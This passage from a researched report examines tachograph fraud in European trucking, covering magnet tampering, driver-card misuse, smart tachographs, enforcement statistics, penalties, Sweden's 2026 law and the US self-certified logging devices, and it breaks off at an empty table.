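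The regulation also required new sensors either to be immune to magnetic fields or to react to them so that the vehicle unit would record a fault. Workshops had to test for manipulation devices and record any they found, along with any missing or broken seals.

A second source of data addresses the root of the problem, because a cheat who controls what one sensor measures must control the second source too and make the two agree. It also restores some of the chance that paper charts gave inspectors to find two facts that conflicted.

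But the improvement reached the roads slowly. The main requirements applied only from October 2012, and nobody had to replace an installed tachograph that still worked. At 400,000 new vehicles a year, about 2.5 million older digital units were probably in service by then, though manufacturers could comply early or upgrade their software. The Commission put the economic life of a truck at about eight years, so some of the old units would have lasted until about 2020.

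The new alarm was also easy to miss. The regulation said that vehicle units should not store motion conflicts on driver cards, and officers in a hurry often read only the cards.

In 2011 the European Commission expected the changes to make manipulation "more complicated, but not impossible". Five years later the European Traffic Police Network, TISPOL, warned that manipulation had become so sophisticated that only technical experts could uncover it, according to *TISPOL warns of evolving Technology for tachograph fraud* (AndrewT, 2016), a post on a software vendor's website. The Dutch and Belgian traffic services had both reported a growing number of sophisticated tampering devices, which supports the warning, although police forces often make such claims when they want more resources, and vendors have products to sell.

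### Genuine cards in the wrong hands

Other cheats misused driver cards rather than tampering with the sensor. Some borrowed a card from a friend who rarely needed it. Others got several cards by telling the authorities that they had lost theirs or by applying in two countries. *Monitoring and Metering* gives the example of a driver who has one card as Jean Moulin of Toulouse and another as Jean Moulin of Antwerp.

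Ghosting could continue in a digital fleet, because a driver can split a long day between two cards just as they could between two paper charts. The certificates do not prevent this, since both cards are genuine. According to Colak and colleagues, the driver card had no PIN or other check that the person using it was its owner. The vehicle unit could therefore verify that a card was genuine but not who was using it, and it had a similar limitation with the sensor, whose identity it could verify without being able to confirm the vehicle's movement.

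To catch duplicate cards, national authorities had to compare their records through a messaging system called TACHOnet. In 2011 Portugal and Denmark had still not connected to it, and Lithuania was answering fewer than 70% of requests. Drivers could also avoid detection by leaving out a middle name in one country. Participation became compulsory in 2018.

In informal estimates given to the European Commission, TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, an association of roadside inspection bodies, put magnets and other manipulation devices at about 30% of tachograph-related offences, and misuse of driver cards at about 40% of tachograph fraud. The Commission said it had no quantified data on the volume of device fraud.

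The figures for card misuse and device tampering are shares of different totals, so they do not show which was more common. Offences can include honest mistakes and paperwork errors, which are not fraud. If a quarter of the offences were of that kind, device tampering would also account for 40% of the fraud. The estimates cannot show whether procedural evasion had declined since the British survey of 1998 either, because they are impressions from across Europe, while the survey counted convictions in one country. Procedural evasion made up about 70% of those convictions.

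The Commission also worried that the encryption was ageing. Colak and colleagues cited forecasts that by about 2016 academics with a lot of computing power might break keys of the length used in the cards. The law had no mechanism for moving to stronger encryption as code-breaking improved. That was a problem for equipment meant to last many years, but people were cheating with magnets, which cost a few pounds and didn't require breaking the encryption.

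### Was it an improvement?

The European Commission wrote in 2011 that people in enforcement widely agreed that the digital tachograph was "a great improvement over the analogue tachograph". The Commission thought fraud had become much harder to commit and conceal, and called the digital tachograph's introduction a success. *Monitoring and Metering* concluded the opposite in 2020: "Overall, the move from analogue to digital wasn't an improvement." In it, Anderson argued that Europe had needed more enforcement rather than new technology.

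Both verdicts rest mainly on what officials thought. The Commission relied on a report by the Joint Research Centre, which found that police, enforcement authorities and haulage firms widely believed that digital tachographs reduced fraud. It admitted that quantitative evidence for this was limited. Anderson cited officials who said they could spot an unrealistic journey about as well as before, but that the new tampering devices were harder to find. He too acknowledged that nobody had collected comparative fraud statistics.

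Neither the Commission nor Anderson was neutral. The Commission had introduced the digital tachograph and was proposing to strengthen it, while Anderson had warned against the prototype and could claim to have been proved right. They also wrote nine years apart, and digital tachographs may well have made cheating harder at first, until better cheating devices came onto the market. The TISPOL warning of 2016 is consistent with this explanation, but it is weak evidence.

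The official counts don't show whether the digital tachograph stopped the cheating. Member states reported about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment from nine million roadside checks in 2007–08, or roughly 3%. But most vehicles still had paper charts then, and earlier reports were not precise enough to compare. British authorities informally put their rate of fraud or manipulation at 10–20% of checks. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in which trucks officers stopped and how thoroughly they checked them.

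It does seem clear that the device changed how drivers cheated. A driver running late could no longer just hide a chart, and needed to have obtained a magnet or a second card beforehand. That probably deterred some normally honest drivers who used to cheat under pressure, but did much less to deter the persistent offenders, who were already paying for hidden switches in the 1990s.

For about fourteen years, trucks with paper charts and trucks with digital tachographs used the same roads under the same rules. Inspectors could have fairly tested whether the digital tachograph reduced cheating by stopping both kinds at random, examining them equally thoroughly and comparing the results. By 2020 most of the fleet was digital, and it was too late to do this on a large scale.

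## What did the smart tachograph change?

Since June 2019, new trucks in the EU have had to carry a smart tachograph, which records the truck's location and lets officers read some of its data by radio as the truck drives past. Both additions fixed weaknesses in the first digital tachograph, but nobody appears to have published figures showing whether tampering fell.

### Positions at set points

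Paper charts showed the towns where a driver's day began and ended, but the first digital tachographs recorded little more than the country. The smart tachograph has a satellite receiver. Under the European Union's Regulation 165/2014, it stores the truck's coordinates at the start and end of each working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also stores the coordinates at each border crossing and whenever the truck loads or unloads.

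Inspectors can therefore once again compare the recorded distance with a map. The device also runs a similar check itself, using its satellite receiver as a second source of movement data. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) describes this check, which compares the distance between two satellite positions with the change in the odometer reading.

Recording a truck's position does little against ghosting. If two drivers swap trucks at Penrith and use borrowed cards, the tachographs store correct coordinates under the wrong names.

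### Reading a truck as it passes

The short-range radio link is designed for a reader about 15 metres in front of the truck. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), an officer inserts a smartcard into the reader and aims the reader at the truck's windscreen from the roadside or another moving vehicle. The truck sends back encrypted data, which the vehicle unit refreshes every 60 seconds. The first version of the smart tachograph sends 19 items and the second sends 25, according to trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024).

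| Kind of data | Items sent |
|---|---|
| Identity of the vehicle | Registration number |
| Current state | Recorded speed; whether the recorded activity is driving; whether a valid driver card is present; whether a second driver card is present; time of the last update |
| Events in the last 10 days (yes or no) | Speeding; driving without a valid card; inserting a card while driving; motion data error; vehicle motion conflict |
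| Faults in the last 10 days | Longest power interruption; faults in the motion sensor or satellite receiver |
| History | Latest attempted security breach; latest time adjustment; last two calibrations (two items); date of installation; whether the last card session closed properly |
| Second version only | Time of the last authenticated position; driving time since the last break; two figures for the longest daily driving time; weekly driving time; two-week driving time |

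The recorded speed may be the most useful item, because the officer can compare it with what the truck is visibly doing. If a truck passes at 80 km/h while its tachograph shows it as stationary, the officer has a strong reason to stop it. The link also sends the motion-conflict alarm, which officers used to miss if they read only the driver card.

The European Commission calls the radio link a "pre-filter". It helps officers choose which trucks to stop, but Regulation 165/2014 forbids any automatic fine or penalty based on the radio data. An officer still has to stop the truck and find the evidence.

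### The privacy limit

The smart tachograph stores the truck's location only occasionally. Its receiver calculates many more positions, which the device uses to check the motion sensor. The law bars everyone from seeing these extra positions and requires the device to delete them once it no longer needs them. On a day with nine hours of driving, the device might store about five positions, plus any border crossings and loading stops. At 80 km/h, the positions stored every three hours of driving would be up to 240 kilometres apart.

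The radio data have similar limits, and never include the driver's identity. Officers must delete the data within three hours unless they point to manipulation or misuse, and must also do so if the roadside check does not confirm the suspicion. These rules prevent officers from using the data for "silent checks" like those of the 1990s.

Inspectors lose some evidence because of these limits. The tachograph records an alarm when it detects a motion conflict, but it doesn't store all the positions that triggered the alarm, so an operator can more easily blame a fault. If a truck returns to its depot at the end of the day, its first and last positions are the same, and only the few in between show where it went. But many long-distance drivers sleep in their cabs, and a full location history would also record much of their private lives. The stored positions are often enough for checking driving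 hours, since inspectors can use them to work out the minimum distance the truck travelled.

### New keys and numbered seals

The smart tachograph also brought stronger encryption, replacing the older ciphers with elliptic-curve signatures and the modern cipher AES. The European Commission's technical rules require the new units to reject first-generation workshop cards, so a corrupt fitter cannot use an old card to recalibrate a new unit. Drivers could keep their old cards until they expired, and the new cards had to work in old units.

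The rules for seals became stricter too. The tachograph must store the seals' identifiers at each calibration, so an inspector can compare the number on a seal with the stored one. If a garage breaks a seal to repair the vehicle, the truck must carry a written statement of when and why, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days. An officer who removes a seal must leave a control card in the tachograph until the inspection ends, and record the numbers of the old seal and any new one.

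This makes it harder to use a counterfeit seal or to blame a broken one on steam cleaning. But it works only if inspectors read the numbers, and Johnston's team found that the security seal users it studied rarely adopted even simple improvements to their checks.

### Independent certification

A tachograph needs a security certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer cannot issue this certificate itself. A document called a protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a motion sensor, without prescribing a design. Independent evaluators test a particular model against those requirements.

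The protection profile (PP) for motion sensors dates from 2017. In March 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications* (2025), which it updated in December. The stated purpose of the clarifications was to make sure that everyone applies the profile in the same way. Otherwise a sensor might pass in one country and fail in another. ENISA does not present them as a response to any particular attack.

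Certification did not catch every weakness. In 2026 the Joint Research Centre listed mandatory security updates for some already approved version 2 tachographs, according to trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*. The list covered two manufacturers, and the requirement began in July for the model from AUMOVIO, the former Continental business, and in September for Stoneridge's.

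Workshops install the update at the next required calibration, which may be two years away. A truck calibrated in June 2026 could keep a known vulnerability until June 2028. Stoneridge is paying for its updates, but AUMOVIO charges for a voucher, which gives some hauliers a reason to delay the update as long as they can.

Even so, this is an improvement. Regulation 165/2014 requires the authorities to make sure manufacturers deal with such weaknesses, and in serious cases they can withdraw a device's approval.

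### Authenticated satellite signals

Someone can spoof a tachograph that relies on satellites by broadcasting false signals that mislead it about its location or time, or jam it by drowning out the real signals. To counter spoofing, the EU has a service called OSNMA, which adds a digital signature to the navigation messages from Europe's Galileo satellites.

Version 2 tachographs were supposed to check this signature from the start, but they became compulsory in August 2023, when the service was still in testing. The European Commission therefore allowed transitional units that recorded every valid satellite position as authenticated. These units could still log an anomaly if the receiver detected jamming or another attack, but they needed a software update to check the finished service's signature, and the 2023 rules did not require owners to install it.

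OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, and since December 2025 newly registered trucks and buses have needed tachographs that can use it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The service helps a receiver recognise navigation data that did not come from Galileo, but it cannot prevent spoofing or jamming. So far it authenticates only the messages. A further service will authenticate the ranging signal, which a receiver uses to work out its distance from the satellite.

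### Twenty years of mixed fleets

The Commission's technical rules of 2016 originally gave international hauliers 15 years to fit smart tachographs. An amendment in 2020 brought the deadlines forward. The main dates appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026), apart from those for version 1 and OSNMA:

| Date | Vehicles affected | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
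| 15 June 2019 | Newly registered | Smart tachograph, version 1 |
| 21 August 2023 | Newly registered | Version 2 |
| 31 December 2024 | Vehicles with paper or older digital tachographs working outside their home country | Replace with version 2 |
| 18 August 2025 | Vehicles with version 1 working outside their home country | Replace with version 2 |
| December 2025 | Newly registered | Version 2 with OSNMA |
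| 1 July 2026 | Vans above 2.5 tonnes carrying goods for hire across borders or within a foreign country | Version 2 |

A truck registered in the summer of 2023 could therefore need a second tachograph within two years. The replacement deadlines were also badly timed for the satellite service. The first came almost seven months before OSNMA was operational, and the second 25 days after. In March 2025, Continental began supplying a unit designed for the finished service (Continental, 2025), but hauliers who had replaced their devices earlier would have bought transitional ones.

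trans.info's *Germany fines first vans without smart tachographs after new rules take effect* (2026) reports that officers on the A7 motorway found three vans without a tachograph less than a week after the rule took effect. The officers fined the drivers and did not let them continue.

The replacement rules do not cover trucks that stay in their home country. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *New requirements applying to tachographs* confirms that domestic hauliers can still use paper charts and first-generation digital tachographs. Trucks with paper, digital and both versions of smart tachograph can therefore lawfully share the road, twenty years after the first digital devices became compulsory.

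EUSPA, the EU's space agency, expects tachographs with OSNMA to be almost universal by 2028. That looks optimistic for domestic fleets, because trucks registered as late as 2023 may keep version 1 until they wear out. Older trucks have no radio link, so a domestic haulier who wants to cheat has a reason to keep them.

### Did tampering fall?

EU enforcement figures show a rise in recording-equipment offences, though they are a poor test of the smart tachograph's effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024) reports that recording equipment accounted for 12% of 3.03 million offences in 2021–22, up from 9% of 2.25 million in the previous two years. The number of these offences therefore rose from about 200,000 to about 360,000.

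Those figures cover every generation of tachograph and end before version 2 came into use. The category includes faulty equipment as well as tampering. Inspections also changed, with officers checking fewer vehicles at the roadside but 44% more companies at their premises, where they tend to find more offences. They had fewer devices for analysing tachograph records, 8,336 instead of 13,031.

The radio link can deter cheating only if officers have readers. EU countries had to supply them by August 2024, but only "to an appropriate extent". A trans.info survey that month covered thirteen of the 27 countries, and eleven of those had some readers. Finland had about one per control station. For Spain, the survey mentioned only Catalonia, where the police had eight. Hungary had none, and Lithuania expected its first in early 2025.

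Police still find tampered tachographs. In 2026 French gendarmes stopped a truck that had travelled 634 kilometres while its tachograph recorded only 301, according to trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*. At 80 km/h, the missing 333 kilometres would take more than four hours to drive. The driver handed over a remote control and admitted using it to hide driving time. The method is much like the radio-controlled fraud of the 1990s, but the article does not say which generation of tachograph the truck had.

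Tampering with magnets has also continued. trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* describes a case in the Spanish province of A Coruña, where officers saw a truck moving and then found that its tachograph had recorded rest. A magnet was attached to the sensor near the gearbox. A technical centre confirmed that the tachograph recorded rest with the magnet in place and worked normally without it. The police reported the driver and the company's manager for suspected forgery.

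The device's generation is unknown here too. Since 2012, EU rules have required new sensors either to resist magnets or to react to them. The truck may have had a newer sensor whose protection failed, or an older one, from which we could learn nothing about smart tachographs.

Arrests have continued since. In November 2026 Spanish police detained two drivers on suspicion of falsifying records, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026).

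From 2027–28, the European Commission's new reporting form will require countries to state how many radio readers their officers have, and how many vehicles with paper, digital and smart tachographs they stopped at the roadside. Countries will also report the number of offences of misuse or manipulation, but not by type of tachograph, so the Commission will still not know how many of the smart tachographs officers checked were found to be manipulated.

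## Which checks and penalties worked?

Roadside checks worked best against devices on the truck, while company audits worked best against missing or inconsistent records. Comparing the tachograph with records kept by someone else could expose both kinds of fraud, but it usually took the most work. It is much harder to say which penalties worked, because governments counted the offences they found and had no good measure of the cheating they missed.

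### What each check can find

| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At the roadside | A device on the truck, a broken seal, somebody else's card, a record of rest while the truck is moving | Well-hidden devices; patterns across a fleet |
| At company premises | Missing records, driving without a card, patterns across many drivers and months | Movement that the sensor never recorded |
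| Against outside records | Journeys or distances missing from the tachograph, whatever the method | Swapped drivers, if the outside record identifies only the truck |

Roadside checks are especially important for finding manipulation because the officer has the truck, the driver and the tachograph in one place, according to *Åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare*, a 2026 report by the Swedish parliament's transport committee (Trafikutskottet). The Swedish transport agency seldom discovers manipulation by reviewing the data that companies send in, probably because tampering with a magnet leaves the same false record on the vehicle unit and the driver card, so comparing them reveals no discrepancy.

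The European Commission noted in 2011 that workshops can see motion sensors and the devices used to manipulate them, but roadside officers rarely can because the parts are hard to reach. Officers therefore look for indirect signs, such as a recorded speed that drops faster than any truck can brake.

Officers need training to spot these signs. According to a 2009 study cited by the Commission, initial training on digital tachographs ranged from 5 hours in Estonia to 100 in Slovakia, and several authorities did not teach officers to identify tachograph fraud. Britain carried out most of its checks with only 258 officers, while France had 3,500 and Germany 5,937. The study attributed the British officers' success to good training and equipment, but the Commission does not compare how much fraud each country's officers caught.

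An audit at a company's premises can cover every driver over many months. This makes it well suited to catching a simple fraud that Andrew Woolfall, a transport solicitor, describes in Commercial Motor's *Drivers' hours falsification* (2017) as the most common tachograph offence. The driver takes their card out of the tachograph when a break is due, keeps driving, and puts it back 45 minutes later. The vehicle unit still records the driving, so comparing its data with the card's exposes the fraud. British operators had to download the vehicle unit's data every 90 days, but the law did not require them to analyse it, and many did not.

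Audits also have a narrower legal reach than roadside checks. Sweden's transport agency can ask only Swedish companies for their data, whereas officers at the roadside can stop anyone. In 2021–22, 36% of the vehicles checked at the roadside across the EU were foreign, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). Sweden can hold a driver liable only after a roadside check, and a company audit can lead to liability only for the company, according to the Swedish government's draft tachograph law, *Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* (2026).

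Outside records, such as the fuel receipts and port photographs in the Wisbech case of the 1990s, work against any method of tampering, because the cheat would have to falsify them as well. British examiners have since begun asking for vehicle tracking data, which many hauliers collect to get cheaper insurance. Toll records and number-plate cameras could also place a truck somewhere at a known time, as the port's photographs did. But these identify only the truck, so they would not expose ghosting unless a delivery note or ferry ticket also named the driver.

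The Wisbech case took two years, but software can make such comparisons much cheaper. In 2019 the Dutch transport inspectorate started using software on a small scale to compare tachograph data with its other information about a carrier, according to trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*. An adviser at the inspectorate called the method affordable, though the article doesn't report how many cheats it caught.

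### What the checks found

EU figures for the digital period begin in 2007–08. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2023) covers 2019–20, and its 2024 successor covers 2021–22. No report for 2023–24 appears to have come out yet. Neither report gives the number of recording-equipment offences at the roadside, but it follows approximately from their percentages and offence rates:

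| Period | Roadside checks or vehicles stopped | Recording-equipment offences | Offences per 100 | Of which misuse or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 9 million | 300,000 | 3 | Not known |
| 2019–20 | 4 million | 176,000 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2021–22 | 3.5 million | 168,000 | 5 | 2.6 |

The apparent steady rise in the rate is weak evidence that cheating rose. The first period includes Britain and the later two do not, and countries may not have counted a "check" in the same way throughout. Covid-19 stopped road transport inspections in most member states for about four months in 2020. One truck can also account for several offences, so the 2007–08 figure does not mean that 3% of trucks were breaking the rules, as the Commission wrote in 2011.

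Recording-equipment offences found at the roadside fell slightly between 2019–20 and 2021–22. The sharp increase in the total came entirely from offences found at company premises, which rose from 26,926 to 192,810.

Most of that rise seems to come from the Netherlands. The Commission's percentages imply that Dutch inspectors found about 155,000 recording-equipment offences at company premises in 2021–22, or 80% of the EU total. Two years earlier, they had found only about 16,000 offences of all kinds at company premises.

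The Dutch increase probably comes from a change in how the inspectorate worked, since hauliers can't have become that much more dishonest in two years. In 2019–20 the inspectorate relied on "monitoring based on trust", under which companies signed agreements with it. These agreements covered 1.4 million days of drivers' work, more than the 885,000 days that inspectors checked. The arrangement was due to end in 2022, when the Dutch planned to monitor more drivers digitally. In 2021–22 inspectors checked nearly three times as many days as in 2019–20, and the share they checked at company premises had risen from 14% to 69%.

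A change in one country's inspections can look like a surge in crime across Europe. Also, some of the 155,000 Dutch offences were probably faults or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

### Why the rates mislead

Officers usually stop the trucks they suspect. If they are good at this, cheating will be more common among the trucks they stop than on the road as a whole, which raises the reported rate. But officers also miss some devices, which lowers it. For example, suppose that 5% of trucks carry a device, that officers stop trucks four times as likely as the average truck to have one, and that they find half of the devices. They will report a rate of 10%, twice the true one. Nobody knows the real values, so the reported rate can't be corrected.

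This is one reason to be careful with the informal British figure of fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of checks. Bert van Voorthuizen, a Dutch inspector, said that between 5% and 30% of inspections found manipulation, depending on whether inspectors knew the latest method. The rate rose to about 30% when they worked it out and fell again when cheats found a new one. If he is right, a falling detection rate can mean that inspectors are missing more of the manipulation.

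Some figures have no denominator. Commercial Motor reports that the British authorities found 440 trucks with manipulated tachographs entering the country in 2016, but not how many trucks they examined. The share with manipulated tachographs would be 22% if they examined 2,000 trucks and about 0.2% if they examined 200,000.

A percentage can also have the wrong denominator. Misuse and manipulation made up 35% of Dutch roadside offences in 2021–22, compared with 6% across the EU, mainly because Dutch officers recorded few roadside offences of other kinds. The gap was much smaller per 1,000 working days checked, at about 2.2 cases of misuse or manipulation in the Netherlands and 1.3 across the EU.

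National comparisons are worse still:

- Malta had one of the highest offence rates in the EU in 2019–20, after checking eight vehicles at the roadside in two years.
- Romania checked about 21% of its drivers' working days in 2021–22, seven times the legal minimum, and found 0.18 offences per 100 days. Poland found 9.57. Romania also reported having no equipment for analysing tachographs, although it had reported 315 units two years earlier.
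- Belgium reported exactly the same numbers of vehicles with paper, digital and smart tachographs in both periods, down to the last digit. Somebody probably copied them.

In 2011 the Commission tried to estimate how many vehicles were breaking the driving-hours or tachograph rules at any time. Officers had found breaches in 9% of the vehicles they checked, and the Commission guessed that the true rate was about half that, or 5%, and that 2% of vehicles were breaking the tachograph rules in particular. It converted these shares into 180,000 and 45,000 vehicles, but 5% and 2% of its own figure of six million vehicles would be 300,000 and 120,000.

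### Checking the workshops

A corrupt approved workshop can make a false record look official. When countries chose workshops for the digital tachograph, they drew on those that already serviced the paper-chart models and tried to exclude any with a history of fraud. The Joint Research Centre estimated that about 30% had such a history. That is a very high share for workshops the system relies on to keep everyone else honest, though it does not mean that 30% of calibrations were false.

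Even after those workshops had been removed, police and inspection bodies still doubted in 2011 that the remaining ones could be trusted. A workshop could pass its vetting and later become dependent on a haulage company that brought it a lot of business. Some transport companies owned the workshops that calibrated their trucks, which seemed to be a particular problem in Germany. EU law did not clearly regulate who could own a workshop.

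Ordinary audits of workshops rarely caught fraud. An auditor who arrives months later can check the paperwork, but the truck has left and its tyres have worn, so a wrong tachograph setting may have an innocent explanation.

The Dutch picked calibrations at random and sent the nearest inspector to ask the workshop to calibrate the same truck again immediately. Nothing about the truck had changed in the meantime, so the two results should match. The workshop could not know in advance which jobs an inspector would repeat. The Commission considered these checks more efficient than audits at catching fraud, but gave no figures for how many false calibrations they exposed.

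### Fines, immobilised trucks and lost licences

A 2009 Commission report found that fines for the most serious offences ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland. Differences in wages and prices explained only part of the gap. Seven of the 27 member states could also send offenders to prison.

The lowest of these fines, €58, is unlikely to have deterred anyone who was ready to buy a device. Edwin Schoonus, a senior Dutch inspector, said that manipulating the equipment usually cost about €3,000, which makes the fine about 2% of the price. He also said that companies earned much more than €3,000 from the manipulation.

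Badly proportioned fines can also encourage drivers to hide evidence. The Italian authorities said their fines for missing driving records were so low that drivers and operators would claim to have no records rather than produce ones that showed an offence with a higher fine. Missing records made up 55% of the offences that Italian inspectors found at company premises in 2021–22, compared with 35% across the EU.

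Sweden's schedule of charges for companies, in the amended ordinance *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2004:865) om kör- och vilotider samt färdskrivare* (2026), partly avoids this. A company that has kept no data for a vehicle can face a charge of 20,000 kronor, the same as for letting a driver use somebody else's card. But the charge for refusing a check is only 4,000 kronor. Deliberately obstructing an inspection is also a crime with a separate fine.

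Immobilising a truck helps to preserve evidence as well as to punish. The Joint Research Centre said French officers would stop trucks that showed obvious signs of fraud at night, but could not get them into a workshop until morning. Unless the officers immobilised the truck, the driver had all night to remove the tampering device. In 2009, only 15 EU member states had laws that explicitly allowed officers to immobilise a vehicle for breaking the rules.

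Losing a licence can cost far more than a fine. EU law lists tachograph fraud among the most serious infringements in its rules on who may run a haulage company, so it can cost the company its right to operate. In Britain, officials called traffic commissioners can ban both drivers and directors. Commercial Motor reports three cases from the summer of 2017:

- A commissioner banned a driver for three years over 13 false records. The driver had said it was the only way to keep the job.
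- A haulage company's director, who admitted buying a magnet to falsify driving hours, got a two-year ban as a director. A court also imposed more than £1,000 in fines.
- Another driver got a 21-year ban for nine offences, which the magazine called exceptional.

Woolfall said that a driver with no card in the tachograph might get a one-month ban, while one with a tampering device would usually get 12 months. The difference makes sense, since a driver can leave out a card on impulse but has to plan to use a device.

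But penalties often fell on the wrong person. The British enforcement agency suspected that company bosses were often behind the more advanced devices, which were complicated to install and tended to turn up across whole fleets. Some countries could punish drivers who had followed their employer's instructions, but their laws had no general criminal liability for companies. A few could penalise customers who agreed delivery times that no driver could lawfully meet, but the Commission found that they did not do so in practice.

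In 2018 Britain let roadside officers fine drivers for past driving-hours offences as well as current ones, and the number of fines then rose nearly tenfold. The rise shows that officers used the new power, but not whether drivers cheated less, because the same stop could now lead to several fines.

### Cheating across borders

TACHOnet, the card-checking system that has been compulsory since 2018, lets national authorities see which driver cards are valid and which drivers have reported lost or stolen. It cannot detect a borrowed card, because the card is valid and its owner has only one. An officer has to find the borrowed card in the truck or on the driver.

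EU law already let a country punish driving-hours offences that its officers discovered, even if they had happened in another member state, but it had no such rule for tachograph offences. A driver might therefore use a tampering device all the way across Germany, switch it off at the Danish border and argue that Denmark could not punish an offence committed in Germany. British drivers with hidden switches had a similar excuse in 1990.

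The EU closed this gap in 2024 with a regulation that lets member states penalise tachograph offences committed in another member state or outside the EU (European Parliament, *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods*). The regulation took effect on 22 May 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Sweden changed its rules in March 2025 to cover offences in the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

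Since the end of 2024, officers at the roadside have also been able to check the last 56 days of a driver's records instead of 28, as CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* explains. Evidence of an offence on a long international trip is now more likely to still fall within that period when the driver is stopped.

### Sweden's law of 2026

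Until recently, Sweden punished tachograph manipulation only with a criminal fine, and the company did not face the administrative charge that many lesser offences carried. A new law, *Lag om åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare* (2026), has applied since 1 August 2026 and allows up to a year in prison.

The law makes it a crime to use a vehicle fitted with equipment that can falsify, block or erase tachograph data. Prosecutors should therefore not have to prove that the driver switched the equipment on, the hardest part of the Wisbech case. The law also punishes anyone who makes, develops, possesses, distributes, transfers or offers for sale a product designed for manipulation, again with up to a year in prison.

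This could reach the suppliers, whom roadside checks rarely affect. Dutch inspectors had already tried to take down online shops that sold manipulated tachographs or installation services. Schoonus said this took little effort and produced great results, "at least in the short term". Swedish police may be unable to act against sellers based abroad, but those sellers' Swedish customers now commit a crime by possessing the product.

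Police officers who reasonably suspect that a driver has used somebody else's card can search the driver and the truck for it. Civilian vehicle inspectors, who are often better placed to discover manipulation, can search the truck for devices and seize what they find, but only if waiting would put the evidence at risk.

These search powers are narrower than the government first proposed. Its draft of March 2026 would have let civilian inspectors search for cards too, and would have covered other serious misuse of driver cards. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman had objected to an earlier version in *Yttrande över promemorian Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* (2025), arguing that more analysis was needed of several proposals and of whether the rules were necessary at all.

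The amended ordinance also requires the police to send the transport agency data on every roadside check, whether or not they find an offence. That should give Sweden a proper count of clean checks, though the way officers choose which trucks to stop will still bias the data. The police must also tell the agency whenever they suspect manipulation, so that it can follow up with the company.

Sweden's transport employers' association supported the plans but argued that new rules would not be enough without more and better roadside checks, according to trans.info's *Sweden plans tougher penalties for tachograph manipulation*. Swedish police carry out about 20,000 checks of driving hours and tachographs a year and have about 360 officers and inspectors qualified to do them. That is about one check per person per week, if each check takes only one person.

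## What happened when US device makers certified their own driving-hours recorders?

The United States let makers certify their own electronic driving-hours recorders, whereas Europe requires independent security certification before anyone can sell a tachograph. Recorded compliance with driving-hours rules improved after the recorders became compulsory in the United States, but researchers did not find the expected fall in crashes. Regulators now allege that some makers helped trucking companies falsify the records.

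### The American recorder

The US counterpart of the tachograph is the electronic logging device (ELD). It connects to the truck's engine and automatically records the time, the truck's location, how far it has gone, and whether the engine is running and the truck is moving. Once the truck reaches 5 mph (8 km/h), the device must log the time as driving. Drivers enter their other work by hand. They and their employers may correct some entries, but the device must keep the original and show the edit.

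US limits on driving hours differ from Europe's. A truck driver may generally drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and must fit that driving into the 14 hours after starting work. Time spent waiting at a warehouse counts toward the 14 hours.

Congress ordered the change to electronic logging devices (ELDs) in 2012, as Levinson recounts in *'Data Driven' Review*. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, published the detailed rule in December 2015. With few exceptions, carriers had to install ELDs by 18 December 2017, according to Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman (2020), in *Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers*. Full enforcement began on 1 April 2018. Carriers that already had older electronic recorders could keep them until December 2019.

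To sell a device, a vendor only had to declare that it met the federal technical standards and register it with FMCSA, according to Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. This was quick and cheap, and it let many vendors compete for small carriers' business. The United States went from a final rule to compulsory use in two years. Europe's digital tachograph took at least eight years to go from prototype to compulsory use, although certification was only one reason it took that long.

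Self-certification is weak because vendors sell to the carriers being inspected, and some carriers want a recorder that is easy to falsify. An honest vendor can lose those customers to a dishonest one. European manufacturers also sell to carriers, but they must first satisfy an evaluator.

### Better compliance, but not fewer crashes

The US Department of Transportation estimated in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. In an earlier FMCSA test, reported in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA* (2014), trucks with electronic logs had a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations and an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them.

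But the test covered only 11 carriers, mostly large ones. The rate of preventable crashes was only 5.1% lower. If the recorders worked by keeping tired drivers off the road, preventable crashes should have fallen most, so something else about those trucks or their drivers probably explains part of the difference.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) is the main study of the mandate itself. It uses crash data and about four million roadside inspection records to compare the period before the mandate with the periods of light and full enforcement. It also compares carriers of different sizes. Most of the largest carriers already had electronic logs, so the mandate changed little for them, and they could serve as a comparison group for the small carriers that had to switch.

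Drivers complied much better with the hours rules after the mandate, but unsafe driving such as speeding increased, and crashes among small carriers did not fall. *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, a summary from Balthrop's university, the University of Arkansas, suggests that the mandate may have contributed to an overall increase in crashes.

The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report* gives national crash counts from an early version of the study:

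| Period | Enforcement | Average truck crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
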